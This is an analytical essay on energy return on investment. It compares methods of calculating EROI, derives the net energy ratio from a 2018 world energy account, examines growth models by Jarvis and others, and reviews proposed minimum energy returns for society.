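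Two years earlier, Aramendia and colleagues had accepted that the external method may better represent how much an energy system could add to society's supply, but cautioned that it can give extremely high returns for self-sufficient producers and overlook their energy requirements. For example, a field that burns 90 of every 100 units it extracts and buys equipment that took 0.1 units to make has an external return of 100. Yet it has to extract 1,000 units to deliver 100, so it depletes its deposit ten times as fast as it delivers energy.

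Norway and Cavalié reply that this matters to engineers studying the process, not to anyone measuring society's surplus. They accept as sound economics the objection that a producer could have sold the energy it burned, but say that the energy is gone either way. That is true of gas burned last year, but a company choosing new pumps can still decide how much gas to burn next year, and more efficient pumps would leave more for customers.

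The choice of method has a large effect on the calculated return. For Chinese coal between 1995 and 2010, Norway and Cavalié calculate external returns of 85 to 220 at the mine, compared with standard returns of 25 to 35. For Chinese oil and gas, the external returns are 35 to 95 and the standard ones 10 to 14. Both methods show a decline over the period, so their results differ much more in level than in direction.

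The external method also needs a rule for producers that supply one another, as when a coal mine runs on diesel from a refinery. Norway and Cavalié give an example with two producers that each buy goods worth 1 unit of energy. The first delivers 10 units and burns another 9 of its own, and the second delivers 20, so together they return 30/2 = 15. If the second producer supplies the 9 units that the first used to burn, the first can deliver 19. Its return seems to jump from 10 to 19, although the pair still delivers 30 units to everyone else. To correct this, Norway and Cavalié count 9/20 of the second producer's purchases, or 0.45 units, as inputs to the first. The first producer's return becomes 19/1.45 = 13.1, and the weighted average of the two is 15 again.

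This problem disappears for the world as a whole, because all the final energy that the energy sector uses is its own output. The three formulas therefore apply directly to the 2018 account. The internal return is the gross figure of 9.4, and the standard return is the net figure of 8.5. The external return is 380.9 EJ divided by the 3.5 EJ in purchases and equipment, or about 107.

The external return of 107 is far too uncertain to be of much use, though it is not wrong. It depends entirely on the 8% of inputs that the researchers know least about. Changes in assumptions that move the gross return between 8.7 and 10 move the external return between about 50 and 450. Dupont and colleagues' estimate is much steadier because they count the on-site energy that the IEA records as own use. They exclude some on-site energy, such as gas burned during extraction, because it never enters those figures.

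None of these choices greatly changes the share of final energy that goes back into supplying energy. It is 10.6% in the 2018 account, or about 9% without distribution losses. With the UN's 2022 figures it is about 11%, and it would reach about 13% if indirect inputs were three times as large as Dupont and colleagues estimate. Even then, four-fifths of that energy would run the sector's existing wells, refineries, power stations and grids. In Dupont and colleagues' own account, replacing worn-out equipment takes only about 0.3% of the world's final energy.

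## How much energy is left for consumption and growth

In the 2018 account, 89% of the world's final energy remains after the energy sector has met its own needs. The economy can't consume or invest all of that, because other industries use up steel, chemicals and transport services in making their products and have to replace machines and buildings that wear out. Fagnart and Germain (2016), in *Net energy ratio, EROEI and the macroeconomy*, therefore proposed the net energy ratio, the share of final energy left for consumption and growth after the running and replacement needs of the whole economy. Dupont and colleagues found that this ratio was 39% in 2018.

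### Deriving the ratio

The derivation uses the energy sector and the final sector of the 2018 account. Four quantities describe what they use up:

- q_e is the share of its own output that the energy sector uses directly, 0.098 in 2018.
- q_f is the energy the final sector uses per dollar of goods, 1.72 megajoules.
- w_e is the value of the goods the energy sector uses up per unit of energy it produces.
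- w_f is the share of its own goods that the final sector uses up, 0.56.

Both w_e and w_f include equipment that wears out. In *Limites energetiques a la croissance economique*, Fagnart and Germain treat this wear as another intermediate input, because an economy that only replaces its old machines has gained nothing.

Suppose for now that households use no energy directly. Of each unit of energy produced, 1 − q_e reaches the final sector, which makes (1 − q_e)/q_f dollars of goods with it. The final sector uses up a share w_f of these goods, and the energy sector takes goods worth w_e. This leaves

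(1 − q_e)(1 − w_f)/q_f − w_e.

If neither sector used anything up, the same unit of energy would yield 1/q_f dollars of goods. Dividing by that maximum gives

net energy ratio = (1 − q_e)(1 − w_f) − q_f × w_e.

For 2018, this is 0.902 × 0.44 − 0.008 = 0.39. Since q_e + q_f × w_e is all the energy the energy sector spends per unit of output, or 1/EROI, the formula can also be written as

net energy ratio = 1 − 1/EROI − (1 − q_e) × w_f.

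The first two terms are the net energy fraction, and the third is what the final sector needs for itself. The two measures would be equal only if the final sector used up none of its own goods.

### Where 100 units of energy go

The table shows where 100 units of final energy go in the 2018 account. The split between intermediate goods and wear, and the split of net output in the last two rows, are calculated from the paper's data.

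| | Units |
|---|---|
| Final energy produced | 100 |
| Energy sector's running and replacement needs | −10.6 |
| Intermediate goods used by the final sector | −42.8 |
| Worn-out equipment and buildings in the final sector | −7.7 |
| **Left for consumption and growth** | **38.9** |
| Goods forgone because households use energy directly | −14.1 |
| **Net output** | **24.8** |
| Of which consumption | 22.3 |
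| Of which expansion | 2.4 |

The 14.1 units in the table are the net output lost when energy goes to consumption instead of the final sector. Homes used 88.3 EJ in 2018, and Dupont and colleagues assign 46.1% of transport energy, or 55.8 EJ, to private and public consumption. Together these come to 34 of the 100 units. With that energy, the final sector could have made another 15 units' worth of goods after covering its own needs. The energy that households use also counts towards net output, but only at its price. A thousand megajoules cost about $15, while the final sector makes about $580 of goods with the same amount, so the 34 units count as only 0.9. Subtracting this from 15 gives 14.1.

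The paper calls this a loss, but the word fits home heating poorly because people value warm rooms as well as goods such as coats. The price of gas is also a poor guide to what they would give up to stay warm. The figure is better read as the goods an economy could make if households used no energy at home or on the road. Even then it is too high, because some of the energy is firewood that families gather themselves, which few factories could use.

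### How much goes into expansion

The 2.4 units in the last row come from the size and growth of the world's capital stock, meaning its equipment and buildings. Investment in 2018 was 25.12% of GDP. About 4.94% of the stock wore out that year, and the economy grew by about 2.3%. If the stock grows at the same rate as the economy, investment has to cover both wear and growth, so

capital intensity = savings rate / (growth rate + depreciation rate) = 0.2512 / (0.0234 + 0.0494) = 3.45.

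The world thus had equipment and buildings worth 3.45 times its yearly GDP. Replacing what wore out took about 17% of GDP. The remaining investment, 8% of GDP or $5.9 trillion, added to the stock. At 1.72 megajoules per dollar, this net investment used 10.2 EJ, or 2.4 of the 100 units.

Only about a tenth of net output therefore went into expansion, and people consumed the rest. The year was not unusual. *Feasibility and Economic Impacts of the Energy Transition* (2021), a later paper by the same team, reports that investment averaged 25.05% of GDP from 2014 to 2018 and that the capital stock grew by 2.27% a year.

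### Why the ratio is less solid than it looks

The largest item in the table, the 42.8 units for intermediate goods, depends on how statisticians record sales between businesses. Suppose a steelworks sells steel for $50 to a machine maker, which sells the finished machine for $100. A third of the $150 in total sales is steel that the machine maker used up, so the net energy ratio is two-thirds, leaving aside wear and the energy sector's needs. If the firms merge and no longer record the steel as a sale, the ratio rises to 1, although they make the same machine with the same energy.

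Most of the energy that seems to disappear into intermediate goods is therefore used in the early steps of making things that people eventually buy. The formula's maximum, 1/q_f, describes an economy in which machine makers need no steel, so an economy that falls short of it isn't necessarily wasting the difference.

One can instead trace energy along the whole supply chain to the final product. With a net energy ratio of 0.39, each unit of goods left over requires 1/0.39, or about 2.6, units of energy in total. That covers the intermediate goods, the replacement of worn-out machines and the energy sector's own needs. On this basis expansion takes 2.4/0.39, or about 6, of the 100 units. Consumer goods take 55, and the energy that households use directly takes 39, including the cost of supplying it. (The second 39 matches the net energy ratio only by coincidence.)

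Dupont and colleagues tested how their results change with the share of the final sector's output that goes into intermediate goods and energy. They estimate this share at 50% for the world, using tables in which it is 43% for the United States and 61% for China. The last two columns below extend their test to expansion.

| Assumed intermediate share | Energy return | Net energy ratio | Expansion, last step only | Expansion, whole supply chain |
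|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9.3 | 47% | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 9.4 | 39% | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| 60% | 9.6 | 31% | 1.9 | 6.2 |

Changing the assumption shifts the net energy ratio by 16 percentage points but hardly affects the energy return. The share of energy that goes into expansion, traced along the whole supply chain, does not change, because GDP, investment and total energy use come from statistics and the assumption affects only how often the accounts count goods on their way to the buyer. The 6 units are therefore a better guide than the 2.4 to how much energy the world would save if it stopped expanding.

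The share of budgets that goes to energy had the largest effect on the return, but varying it left the net energy ratio at 39%. Much larger changes in the return would affect the ratio more, but even an energy sector that needed no inputs would raise it only to 44%.

If the return fell to 5 because the energy sector used more of its own energy, the ratio would drop to about 35%. It would drop further, to about 29%, if the sector instead needed more goods and equipment, because the return leaves out the earlier steps in making them.

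### Checking the estimate against emissions

Carbon footprint researchers have measured expansion differently. In *Consumption-based greenhouse gas emissions accounting with capital stock change*, Chen, Ohshita and colleagues (2018) used tables of trade between industries around the world to assign the emissions from building a factory to the products it makes as it wears out. When the world builds factories and other capital faster than they wear out, a year's emissions exceed those assigned to that year's consumption, and the gap is the emissions from net expansion. From 1995 to 2009, the gap averaged 7.4% of greenhouse gas emissions and 8.3% of carbon dioxide emissions.

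These shares are close to the 6% calculated for energy, and they should be a little higher for two reasons. Making cement releases carbon dioxide from limestone as well as from fuel, and the capital stock was growing faster then. The emissions embodied in the stock rose from 84 to 116 billion tonnes, or about 2.3% a year, while emissions per unit of capital fell by about 1% a year, which implies that the stock itself grew by a little over 3% a year. At that pace, the same calculation for 2018 would give nearly 9 units instead of 6.

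The estimate of 6 may be somewhat low, because the model has only one kind of good and so assumes that a dollar of new buildings takes as much energy as a dollar of haircuts. According to Environmental Footprints' *The Carbon Footprint of Capital*, investment makes up about a quarter of world output but causes about 30% of greenhouse gas emissions. *Capital in the American carbon, energy, and material footprint* (Berrill, Miller and colleagues, 2020) found that worn-out capital accounted for 19% of the US energy footprint in 2012. In the 2018 account, replacing worn-out capital takes only about 11% of the world's energy when traced along the supply chain. The 19% and 11% figures cover different economies, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if capital goods take more energy than average.

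The energy needed for growth also depends on the kind of capital being built. Kennedy (2022), in *Capital, energy and carbon in the United States economy*, found that a dollar invested in buildings or equipment took about 7 megajoules of energy, compared with 2.9 for intellectual property. US capital assets grew by 24% between 2004 and 2019 with almost no change in primary energy use, partly because intellectual property made up a growing share of them. An economy that grows by building power plants and robots may not get the same saving.

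### How much could be reinvested

Expansion today uses much less energy than the reinvestable surplus, which also includes what people now consume. If everyone stopped buying consumer goods and the final sector made new machines and buildings instead, expansion would use about 24 units on the table's basis instead of 2.4, so the same factories and energy supply would produce ten times as much investment.

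Redirecting the energy that households use directly would raise the figure to 39, or 16 times the present amount. This could not happen at once, because the final sector would have to use 61% more energy and would need more factories to do so.

Both figures are upper limits because they assume a single all-purpose good that can be either consumed or invested. In practice, a bakery can't make turbines, and making ten times as many new machines would first require more machine shops. But the figures do show that the main room for faster growth is in saving more. Reinvesting a quarter of the consumer goods would more than triple net investment, far more than any improvement in the energy return could achieve at the present rate of saving.

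### Surplus without workers

How much consumption belongs in the surplus depends on why people consume. Workers need food, housing and transport, so some of their consumption is an input to production. Costanza and Herendeen (1984), in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy*, built this idea into their models of 87 US industries by treating households and government as producing sectors. If all consumption counts as an input, the surplus shrinks to little more than the energy used to expand the economy. But people in a rich country buy many things that have nothing to do with their ability to work, so only part of their consumption should count as an input.

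In a fully automated economy, production would not depend on people consuming anything, so all 39 units could in principle be reinvested. However, the 2018 account hardly includes the energy needed to run and replace robots and computers, which may wear out sooner than offices and roads. If the final sector's capital lasted 10 years instead of 20, replacing it would take twice as much energy each year, and the net energy ratio would fall from 39% to 31%.

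People would also still heat and cool their homes, cook, and travel for leisure. Of the 34 units that households use directly, about 21 go to homes and 13 to travel. Commuting would end, but that would save fewer than 7 units even if commuting made up half of household travel. Businesses could save some of the energy they use to heat and light workplaces, though computers would still need cooling.

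It is easier to estimate how much energy people need than how much they would want. *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland and the space for affluence* cites estimates that a decent life takes about 10 to 30 gigajoules of final energy per person per year, including the energy used to make goods and provide services. In 2018 the world produced about 55 gigajoules per person. Providing this minimum for everyone would have taken 18 to 54% of that, while consumption of all kinds took about 94%.

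People who own a rapidly growing economy would probably want much more than the minimum. But human needs depend on the number of people, while the surplus grows with the economy. If energy output grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, 30 gigajoules per person would take about 5% of that output.

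## How reinvested energy becomes growth

In 2018 about 6 of every 100 units of the world's final energy went into expansion, and the world economy grew by 2.3%. How much growth reinvested energy brings depends on how much the new equipment produces and how long it lasts. The simplest model of this process, in Andrew Jarvis's *Energy returns and the long-run growth of global industrial society* (2018), treats the world economy as a single stock of infrastructure that captures energy and uses some of it to build more infrastructure.

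### Jarvis's growth model

Write x for the world's yearly primary energy use and X for the energy that went into making its infrastructure, which for Jarvis means everything from oil rigs to houses. Each year the economy turns a share η of its primary energy into new infrastructure, and a share k of the old infrastructure decays. The stock therefore changes each year by

ηx − kX.

Jarvis assumes that energy use rises in proportion to the stock, so that X = λx, where λ is a fixed number of years. Dividing the yearly change by X gives the growth rate:

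r = η/λ − k.

World primary energy use, including firewood and food, grew by about 2.7% a year between 1900 and 2014. Another data set shows 2.4% a year between 1850 and 2010, so Jarvis uses 2.5%. He assumes that infrastructure lasts 40 years on average, a figure for large energy installations, so 2.5% of it decays each year. The economy must then build infrastructure equal to 5% of its stock each year, half of it to replace what decays. Jarvis sets λ to one year, so η is also 5%, which means that 5 of every 100 units of primary energy become infrastructure and the other 95 run the economy or go to waste.

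Those 5 units of infrastructure capture 5 units of energy in their first year and a little less each year as they decay at 2.5% a year. Over their life they capture 5/0.025 = 200 units. Jarvis divides this by all 100 of the original units, including the 95 that never became infrastructure, and gets a return of 2:1. The infrastructure takes about 28 years to return the original 100 units.

This return is consistent with the 9.4 for the world's energy sector. The 9.4 includes only the energy that the sector needs, while Jarvis also counts the energy people use to cook dinner or drive to work.

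### Costlier supply and better use

Jarvis argues that growth makes energy harder to supply because a larger economy must draw its resources from further away and deliver them to more places. He measures this with supply efficiency, the share of primary energy left after extraction, processing and all transport. It is now about 0.5, and he estimates from a fitted trend that it falls by about 0.3% a year when energy use grows by 2.5% a year. At that rate, it has fallen by about a third since 1900.

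In Jarvis's account, growth continued because engines, boilers and other devices improved at about the same pace as energy supply became less efficient. He finds that the product of the two efficiencies stayed near 0.23, give or take 0.04, so the growth rate could hold steady. He expects this to end at a "wall", since no device can improve forever, but he sees a lot of room left for improvement, for example in generating more electricity directly from wind and sunlight.

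This claim agrees in direction with the evidence on fossil fuels, whose return fell slightly at delivery after 1971 but not at the useful stage. It is less certain that better devices exactly offset the losses in supply. In Jarvis's regressions, a 10% rise in primary energy came with a rise of about 12% in useful energy, so better devices seem to have more than made up for those losses. He also has no measurement of the last step, in which useful energy becomes infrastructure, and instead infers an efficiency of 24% from the growth rate. The data therefore can't show whether the share of energy going into infrastructure stayed constant.

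### What the 2:1 return depends on

The return in the model is (η/λ)/k, and η/λ is the sum of growth and decay, so

return = 1 + growth rate / decay rate.

By this formula, any growing economy has a return above 1, and the return is exactly 2 whenever decay equals growth. Jarvis inferred this equality, rather than measuring it, from the lifespan of large energy installations, which he thinks determine the pace of everything else. The table shows the results for other decay rates, with growth held at 2.5% and λ at one year.

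| Average life of infrastructure | Decay per year | Primary energy turned into infrastructure | Return | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 1.25% | 3.75% | 3 | 32 |
| 40 years | 2.5% | 5% | 2 | 28 |
| 20 years | 5% | 7.5% | 1.5 | 22 |
| 10 years | 10% | 12.5% | 1.25 | 16 |

The same growth rate fits a return of 3 or of 1.25. Short-lived infrastructure gives back less in total but gives it back sooner.

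Forty years is probably too long for an average lifetime. Dupont and colleagues use 25 years for the energy sector's equipment and 20 for everything else. *Economy-wide rebound and the returns on investment in energy efficiency* (Jarvis and King, 2024) reports that the usual estimates of decay for an economy's capital are 3 to 5% a year, which would give a return between 1.5 and 1.8. Jarvis and King use a model to estimate decay from the growth record, and get 9% a year for structures that capture energy and 13% for those that make its use more efficient. Their rates are high partly because they count all output as investment, including a toy that lasts a few months but helps a child's brain develop.

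The 5% share depends on the value assumed for λ. Jarvis justifies a value of one year by saying that the economy uses up each year's energy within the year. But λ in his equation is the energy contained in the infrastructure divided by yearly energy use, which need not be one year. In the 2018 account, the world's capital was worth about $252 trillion. At 1.72 megajoules per dollar, that is 433 exajoules, or about one year's final energy, but tracing the energy along the whole supply chain gives more than two years' worth. If λ were two years, the share would be 10%. Jarvis cites earlier estimates of 2.5% and about 10%, so the true share could well be half or twice his figure. The return of 2:1 would not change, because it depends only on growth and decay.

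Jarvis's decision to treat all infrastructure alike matters more for questions about faster growth. He argues that a house is as necessary for getting energy as an oil rig, because it shelters the people who run the system. He compares the economy to a body, in which the gut feeds the muscles and the muscles feed the gut. That is a reasonable description of an economy that depends on workers and keeps its proportions as it grows. However, his model cannot show what would happen if people built more power stations and fewer houses. It also includes no consumption that people could cut back, because all the energy left after supply goes into infrastructure.

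Averaging over all uses of energy also misleads him about solar power. He reasons that a technology designed to last less than 28 years can't give society a net return, because energy takes that long to break even. But that figure is an average, and most uses of energy never produce any. The solar plant described earlier makes up for the energy it uses in 3.6 years, so it would be a net producer even if it lasted only ten.

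The model explains changes in growth less convincingly. Since Jarvis holds the invested share fixed, he has to explain fast growth by slow decay. Infrastructure would have lasted about 100 years on average at the peak of the 1960s boom, but only about 25 years in the slumps of the 1930s and 1990s. In a later model, Jarvis and King keep decay rates constant and explain the faster growth after the Second World War by a shift of investment to where it returned more. Before the war, about 70% of output went into efficiency, where a dollar returned less than a dollar, while a dollar spent on structures that captured more energy returned about $2.50. Both models roughly reproduce the same record, so growth data alone aren't enough to choose between them. The later explanation is more plausible because it doesn't require the world's buildings and machines to have become four times as durable and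 then lost that gain.

### Same return, different growth

Surplus energy leads to growth only once people build machines to use it. This idea is central to *A theoretical framework to consider energy transfers within growth theory* (Leiva, Ramirez and Schramski, 2018), in which growth draws on surplus energy but happens through the accumulation of "prime movers", the engines, computers and workers that put energy to use. When energy is plentiful, the number of prime movers limits growth.

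Fagnart, Germain and Peeters (2020), in *Can the Energy Transition Be Smooth?*, derive a simple rule for how fast the energy supply can grow:

energy supply in one period / energy supply in the period before = share of output invested in the energy sector × energy return.

The model uses 16-year periods, and equipment built in one period supplies energy in the next, then wears out. The return is the energy the equipment supplies divided by the energy used to build it. Suppose an economy uses 100 units of energy in a period and puts 15% of its output into energy equipment with a return of 10. Building the equipment takes 15 units of energy, and it supplies 150 in the next period, which is growth of 2.6% a year. If the return were 5, the economy would have to invest 30% of its output to grow as fast.

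As with the solar panels, how long the return takes matters as much as its size. If the same tenfold return took 8 years instead of 16, reinvesting the same 15% would give growth of 5.2% a year.

*Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners* gives a more extreme comparison, based on Japanese data from 2002. Coal power and wind power both had a return of 6. A coal plant made up for the energy used in its construction in 0.15 years, or about eight weeks, because most of its energy needs came later, while it was running. A wind farm took 3.4 years. If each technology put 20% of its output into building more plants of its own kind, coal capacity could grow by 73% a year and wind capacity by about 2%. The wind figures were already out of date when the paper appeared in 2011, and nobody could expand coal power by 73% a year, because building a power station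 takes more than energy. The example still shows that two technologies with the same return can support very different rates of growth.

### A growth formula with two sectors

The 2018 two-sector model by Dupont and colleagues contains all the figures needed to calculate how fast the world economy could grow if it reinvested everything. The calculation below uses their parameters, but they did not do it themselves. A gigajoule (GJ) is a thousand megajoules.

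| | Final sector, per dollar of goods | Energy sector, per GJ of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used | q_f = 0.00172 GJ | q_e = 0.098 GJ |
| Goods used up | x_f = $0.474 | x_e = $3.31 |
| Equipment and buildings needed | v_f = $1.72 | v_e = $39.1 |
| Share that wears out each year | d_f = 5% | d_e = 4% |

Suppose households consume nothing, so that all energy goes to industry and all spare goods become new equipment. To deliver q_f of energy for each dollar of goods, the energy sector must produce somewhat more, because it uses some of its own output:

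e = q_f / (1 − q_e) = 0.00191 GJ.

Now follow $100 of goods. The final sector uses up $47.4 of them and needs another $8.6 to replace worn-out equipment. The energy sector takes $0.6 of goods for its operations and $0.3 for replacement. This leaves $43.1 for expansion. Producing $100 of goods a year takes $172 of equipment and buildings in the final sector and $7.5 in the energy sector, or about $179 altogether. The stock can therefore grow by 43.1/179, or 24% a year. As a formula, the maximum growth rate is

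g = [1 − x_f − d_f × v_f − e × (x_e + d_e × v_e)] / (v_f + e × v_e).

At that rate the economy would double in a little over three years. Only about a tenth of net output went into expansion in 2018, and a tenth of 24% is close to the actual 2.3%, so the amount of saving explains most of the gap. Carter (1974) reached a related conclusion in *Energy, Environment, and Economic Growth*, using a more detailed model of the United States. New energy technologies and stricter pollution control together lowered the economy's long-run growth potential, but higher consumer saving could offset this.

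The formula has a second form, which uses the net energy ratio. Fagnart and Germain had already shown that a lower ratio slows growth when the saving rate stays the same. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by 1 − q_e gives

g = net energy ratio / [(1 − q_e) × v_f + q_f × v_e].

The denominator is now the number of years of energy production that would equal the energy used in the last step of making all the economy's equipment and buildings. With the 2018 figures, it is 1.62 years, and 0.39/1.62 is again 24% a year. The growth rate is therefore the surplus divided by this time, so even a large surplus brings slow growth if the time is long.

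Unlike the net energy ratio, the 24% maximum doesn't change with the share of output that goes into intermediate goods, because the time in the formula shrinks along with the ratio. It depends more on the assumed life of equipment, falling from 29% to 21% as the life in the final sector rises from 15 to 25 years, the range Dupont and colleagues consider plausible. Shorter lives give a higher maximum only because the researchers calculate the size of the capital stock from investment, and a stock that wears out faster must be smaller.

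The larger problem with the 24% is that the formula leaves out labour. It counts everything workers now consume as surplus and omits the need for more workers, although equipment growing by 24% a year would need 24% more workers every year to operate it. If robots did the work, they would have to be counted as equipment. The formula also keeps techniques fixed, with no learning or switch to cheaper methods. It assumes that new equipment starts work as soon as the economy has made the goods for it, and because it has only one all-purpose good, it omits the bottlenecks that appear in models with many industries.

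### Two ways to reach a return of 3

These limits matter less for comparing one energy sector with another. Suppose the energy return falls from 9.4 to 3. The return in this model is 1/[q_e + q_f × (x_e + d_e × v_e)], so it can fall because the energy sector uses more running energy, buys more goods or needs more equipment. In each row of the table, one of these changes and everything else stays at its 2018 value.

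| Energy sector | Energy return | Left for expansion, per $100 of goods | Equipment and buildings, per $100 of goods a year | Maximum growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2018 | 9.4 | $43.1 | $179 | 24.0% |
| More running energy (q_e = 0.325) | 3 | $42.8 | $182 | 23.5% |
| More purchased goods (x_e = $135) | 3 | $17.9 | $179 | 10.0% |
| More equipment (v_e = $3,340) | 3 | $17.9 | $808 | 2.2% |

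The same return of 3 allows growth of 23.5% a year in one case and 2.2% in another.

Running energy does so little harm because the energy sector replaces it from its own output within the year. To deliver as much as before, the sector has to produce a third more, so it needs a third more equipment. For every $100 of goods the economy makes, its equipment rises from $7.5 to $10, a small increase next to the $172 of equipment in the final sector. The net energy ratio drops from 39% to 29%, but less of each unit of energy reaches the final sector, so that sector has less equipment to expand, and the two effects nearly cancel.

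Equipment slows growth because it wears out, and replacing it takes $25 of every $100 of goods. It also ties up output for years before it has produced as much as it took to make. The case with more purchased goods separates the two effects, since the energy sector uses those goods up within the year. Supplying them lowers the maximum from 24% to 10%. Having to build up a large stock of equipment accounts for the rest of the drop, from 10% to 2.2%.

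Shorter-lived equipment would weaken the second effect. If the energy sector's equipment lasted 10 years instead of 25 and the same amount wore out each year, the sector would need $1,335 of equipment per GJ instead of $3,340. The energy in that equipment would equal 2.3 years of output, down from 5.7. The return would still be 3, but the maximum growth rate would almost double, to 4.2%.

The equipment case is extreme because equipment makes up so little of the energy sector's needs today that the sector would have to use 85 times as much per unit of energy before the return fell to 3. The contrast with the running-energy case is also partly due to how the return counts energy. Goods that contain one GJ cost about $580, because the figure of 1.72 megajoules per dollar covers only the last step of production, while the goods needed to produce one GJ of running energy cost about $5. If the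 return counted the whole supply chain, roughly half as much extra equipment would bring it down to 3, and the maximum growth rate would be about 6% instead of 2.2%, which is still only a quarter of the rate with more running energy.

With q_e at 0.325, running energy raises the gross energy needed for every dollar of goods by a third, so the economy uses up fuel deposits or suitable land a third faster for the same output. The growth rate doesn't reflect this faster depletion. The formula has no resource limit, although at 24% a year energy production would grow almost ninefold in a decade. If total energy production had a ceiling, the economy with the higher running needs would reach it at a smaller size. At such growth rates, though, energy production grows by a third in less than a year and a half.

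## Whether growth needs a minimum energy return

In the two-sector model, an economy with an energy return of 3 can grow by anywhere from 2.2% to 23.5% a year, depending on what the energy sector uses up. Many energy researchers nevertheless think that a modern economy needs a certain minimum return, and have proposed values from 3 to 30. *Energy Mix Constraints Imposed by Minimum EROI for Societal Sustainability* (2025) calculates how much wind and solar power an electricity system can contain before its average return drops below the minimum. The limit is 90% of the mix if the minimum is 10, but about 60% if it is 30.

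### Where the proposed minimums come from

Hall, Balogh and Murphy made the first proposal for a minimum return in 2009. They started with oil at the well, where a return of 1.1 leaves a small surplus. But nobody can use oil at the well, so they argued that the energy invested should include the energy needed to deliver and use the fuel, including the energy that goes into trucks and roads. They estimate that this roughly triples the return required, to about 3, in a passage that appears in the economist John Quiggin's blog post *Energy return* (2021).

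This step counts some uses of surplus energy as energy needed to produce it. A society with less energy could build fewer trucks and roads, so 3 is not a physical limit. The same researchers suggested minimums of about 5 for a present-day society and about 12 to 14 for a growing capitalist economy. In their review of the proposed minimums, *EROI minimum et croissance économique*, Court and Fizaine (2023) point out that no explicit calculation supports the 5. They also regard the minimum of 7 that Weißbach and colleagues proposed for rich countries in 2013 as a rough guess.

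In *Energy, EROI and quality of life*, Lambert, Hall and colleagues compared estimates of energy return across countries with measures such as literacy, access to clean water and the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Countries with higher returns tended to do better on these measures, but only up to a return of about 20.

Later researchers read very different minimums into this result. Court and Fizaine conclude from it that a country needs a return of about 15 to reach an index value of 0.7. Norway and Cavalié cite it as showing that countries above 0.75 generally have a return above 20, and the 2025 paper on energy mixes cites it for a minimum of 30. None of these numbers is strictly a minimum. A return of 20 is the point above which further increases stop helping, so it is little guide to how low a return a country could manage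 with. Lambert and colleagues also drew a "Pyramid of Energetic Needs", which lists the return that oil would need at the well to support various activities. Its caption, reproduced in Energy Skeptic's *How much net energy return required to prevent collapse?*, describes some of the values as "increasingly speculative".

Brandt (2017), in *How Does Energy Resource Depletion Affect Prosperity?*, modeled an economy of four sectors that buy from one another. When depletion makes energy harder to get, the energy sector needs more from the other three, which then need more energy and more of each other's products. As the energy return falls, the output left for people to use as they like shrinks slowly at first and then faster, with serious losses at a return of around 5. Like the net energy cliff, which leaves out the needs of other industries, this decline has no sharp threshold.

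Fizaine and Court (2016), the economists who also wrote the 2023 review, concluded from US data that growth requires a return of at least 11. Court (2019), in *An estimation of different minimum exergy return ratios required for society*, measured exergy, the part of energy that can do work, and found that the minimum changes as technology improves.

| Proposal | Minimum return | What it is needed for | Basis |
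|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, Balogh and Murphy, 2009 | 3 | Delivering and using oil | Rough energy account |
| Hall, Balogh and Murphy, 2009 | About 5 | A present-day society | Educated guess |
| Hall, Balogh and Murphy, 2009 | 12 to 14 | Growth in a capitalist economy | Educated guess |
| Lambert and colleagues | Above 20 | The highest levels of development | Correlation across countries |
| Fizaine and Court, 2016 | 11 | Growth in the United States | Regression on energy spending |
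| Brandt | About 5 | Avoiding a steep loss of discretionary output | Four-sector model |
| Court | Above 20 in 1900, about 6 since the 1970s | A modern society | Efficiency of energy conversion |

### Energy return inferred from spending

Few countries record the energy that their energy industries use, but all of them have prices and GDP. King, Maxwell and Donovan (2015), in *Comparing World Economic and Net Energy Metrics, Part 1*, therefore calculated a substitute for energy return, which they call the energy intensity ratio:

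energy intensity ratio = energy that a dollar buys / energy used per dollar of GDP.

In 2010 the 44 countries in the data used 10.5 megajoules per dollar of GDP, in 2005 dollars. If oil costs $10 per thousand megajoules, a dollar buys 100 megajoules, and the ratio of energy bought per dollar to energy used per dollar of GDP is 100/10.5 = 9.5. Court and Fizaine's long-term series for coal, oil and gas uses the same formula with an adjustment for the producer's profit.

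When analysts apply the formula to all the energy in an economy, the energy cancels out. If an economy uses E units at an average price p, a dollar buys 1/p units and a dollar of GDP takes E/GDP units. The ratio is then GDP/(p × E), which is GDP divided by total spending on energy. With the adjustment for profit, this becomes

energy return = (1 + profit rate) / energy's share of GDP.

Fizaine and Court found that between 1960 and 2010 the US economy grew more slowly when it spent a larger share of GDP on energy, after allowing for investment, population and unemployment. Their fitted growth rate reached zero when energy took 11% of GDP, which would have required an average energy price about twice the level at the time. If producers earn 20% on their costs, spending 11% of GDP on energy corresponds to an energy return of 1.2/0.11, or about 11. Their minimum return therefore restates the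 maximum level of spending as an energy return, and they calculated it without measurements of wells, mines or power stations.

Economists at the OECD later found a similar relationship in its mostly rich member countries. Court and Fizaine's explanation is that when energy becomes more expensive, firms produce less and raise their prices. Households need almost as much energy as before, so they cut back on other things, while the energy producers who gain from the higher price spend little of their extra profit. This is a plausible account of what happened after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and Fizaine and Court's statistical tests suggest that changes in energy spending came before changes in growth. But the same thing would happen if exporters held back oil, even if the physical energy return hadn't fallen. The evidence is about price shocks, so it can't show how an economy would respond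 if that return fell slowly enough for people to replace their cars and boilers. Court and Fizaine call the statistical evidence fragile, because few recessions have followed a surge in energy spending.

King and colleagues' comparisons show how strongly prices affect the ratio. Grandell, Hall and Höök made the estimates for Norway based on industry inputs, and Gagnon, Hall and Brinker made those for the world.

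| | 1999 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World oil, from prices | 46 | 16 | 11 |
| World oil and gas, from industry inputs | 35 | 18 | – |
| Norwegian oil, from prices | 73 | 29 | 21 |
| Norwegian oil, from industry inputs | 40 | 26 | 20 |
| Norwegian oil and gas, from industry inputs | 56 | 47 | 40 |

Between 1999 and 2008, the price-based return on Norwegian oil fell by 71%. The return based on industry inputs fell by half for oil, and by only 29% for oil and gas together. All these returns fell, so prices do partly reflect how hard oil is to extract, but they also reflect much else. King and colleagues cite research that attributes the rise in oil prices from 2003 to 2008 mainly to unexpected demand from Asia, and they leave it to future work to separate such effects from a real change in the energy needed for production. In their gas data, unusually low prices reported for Russian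 households made the world's average return on household gas jump in 1993 and 1994.

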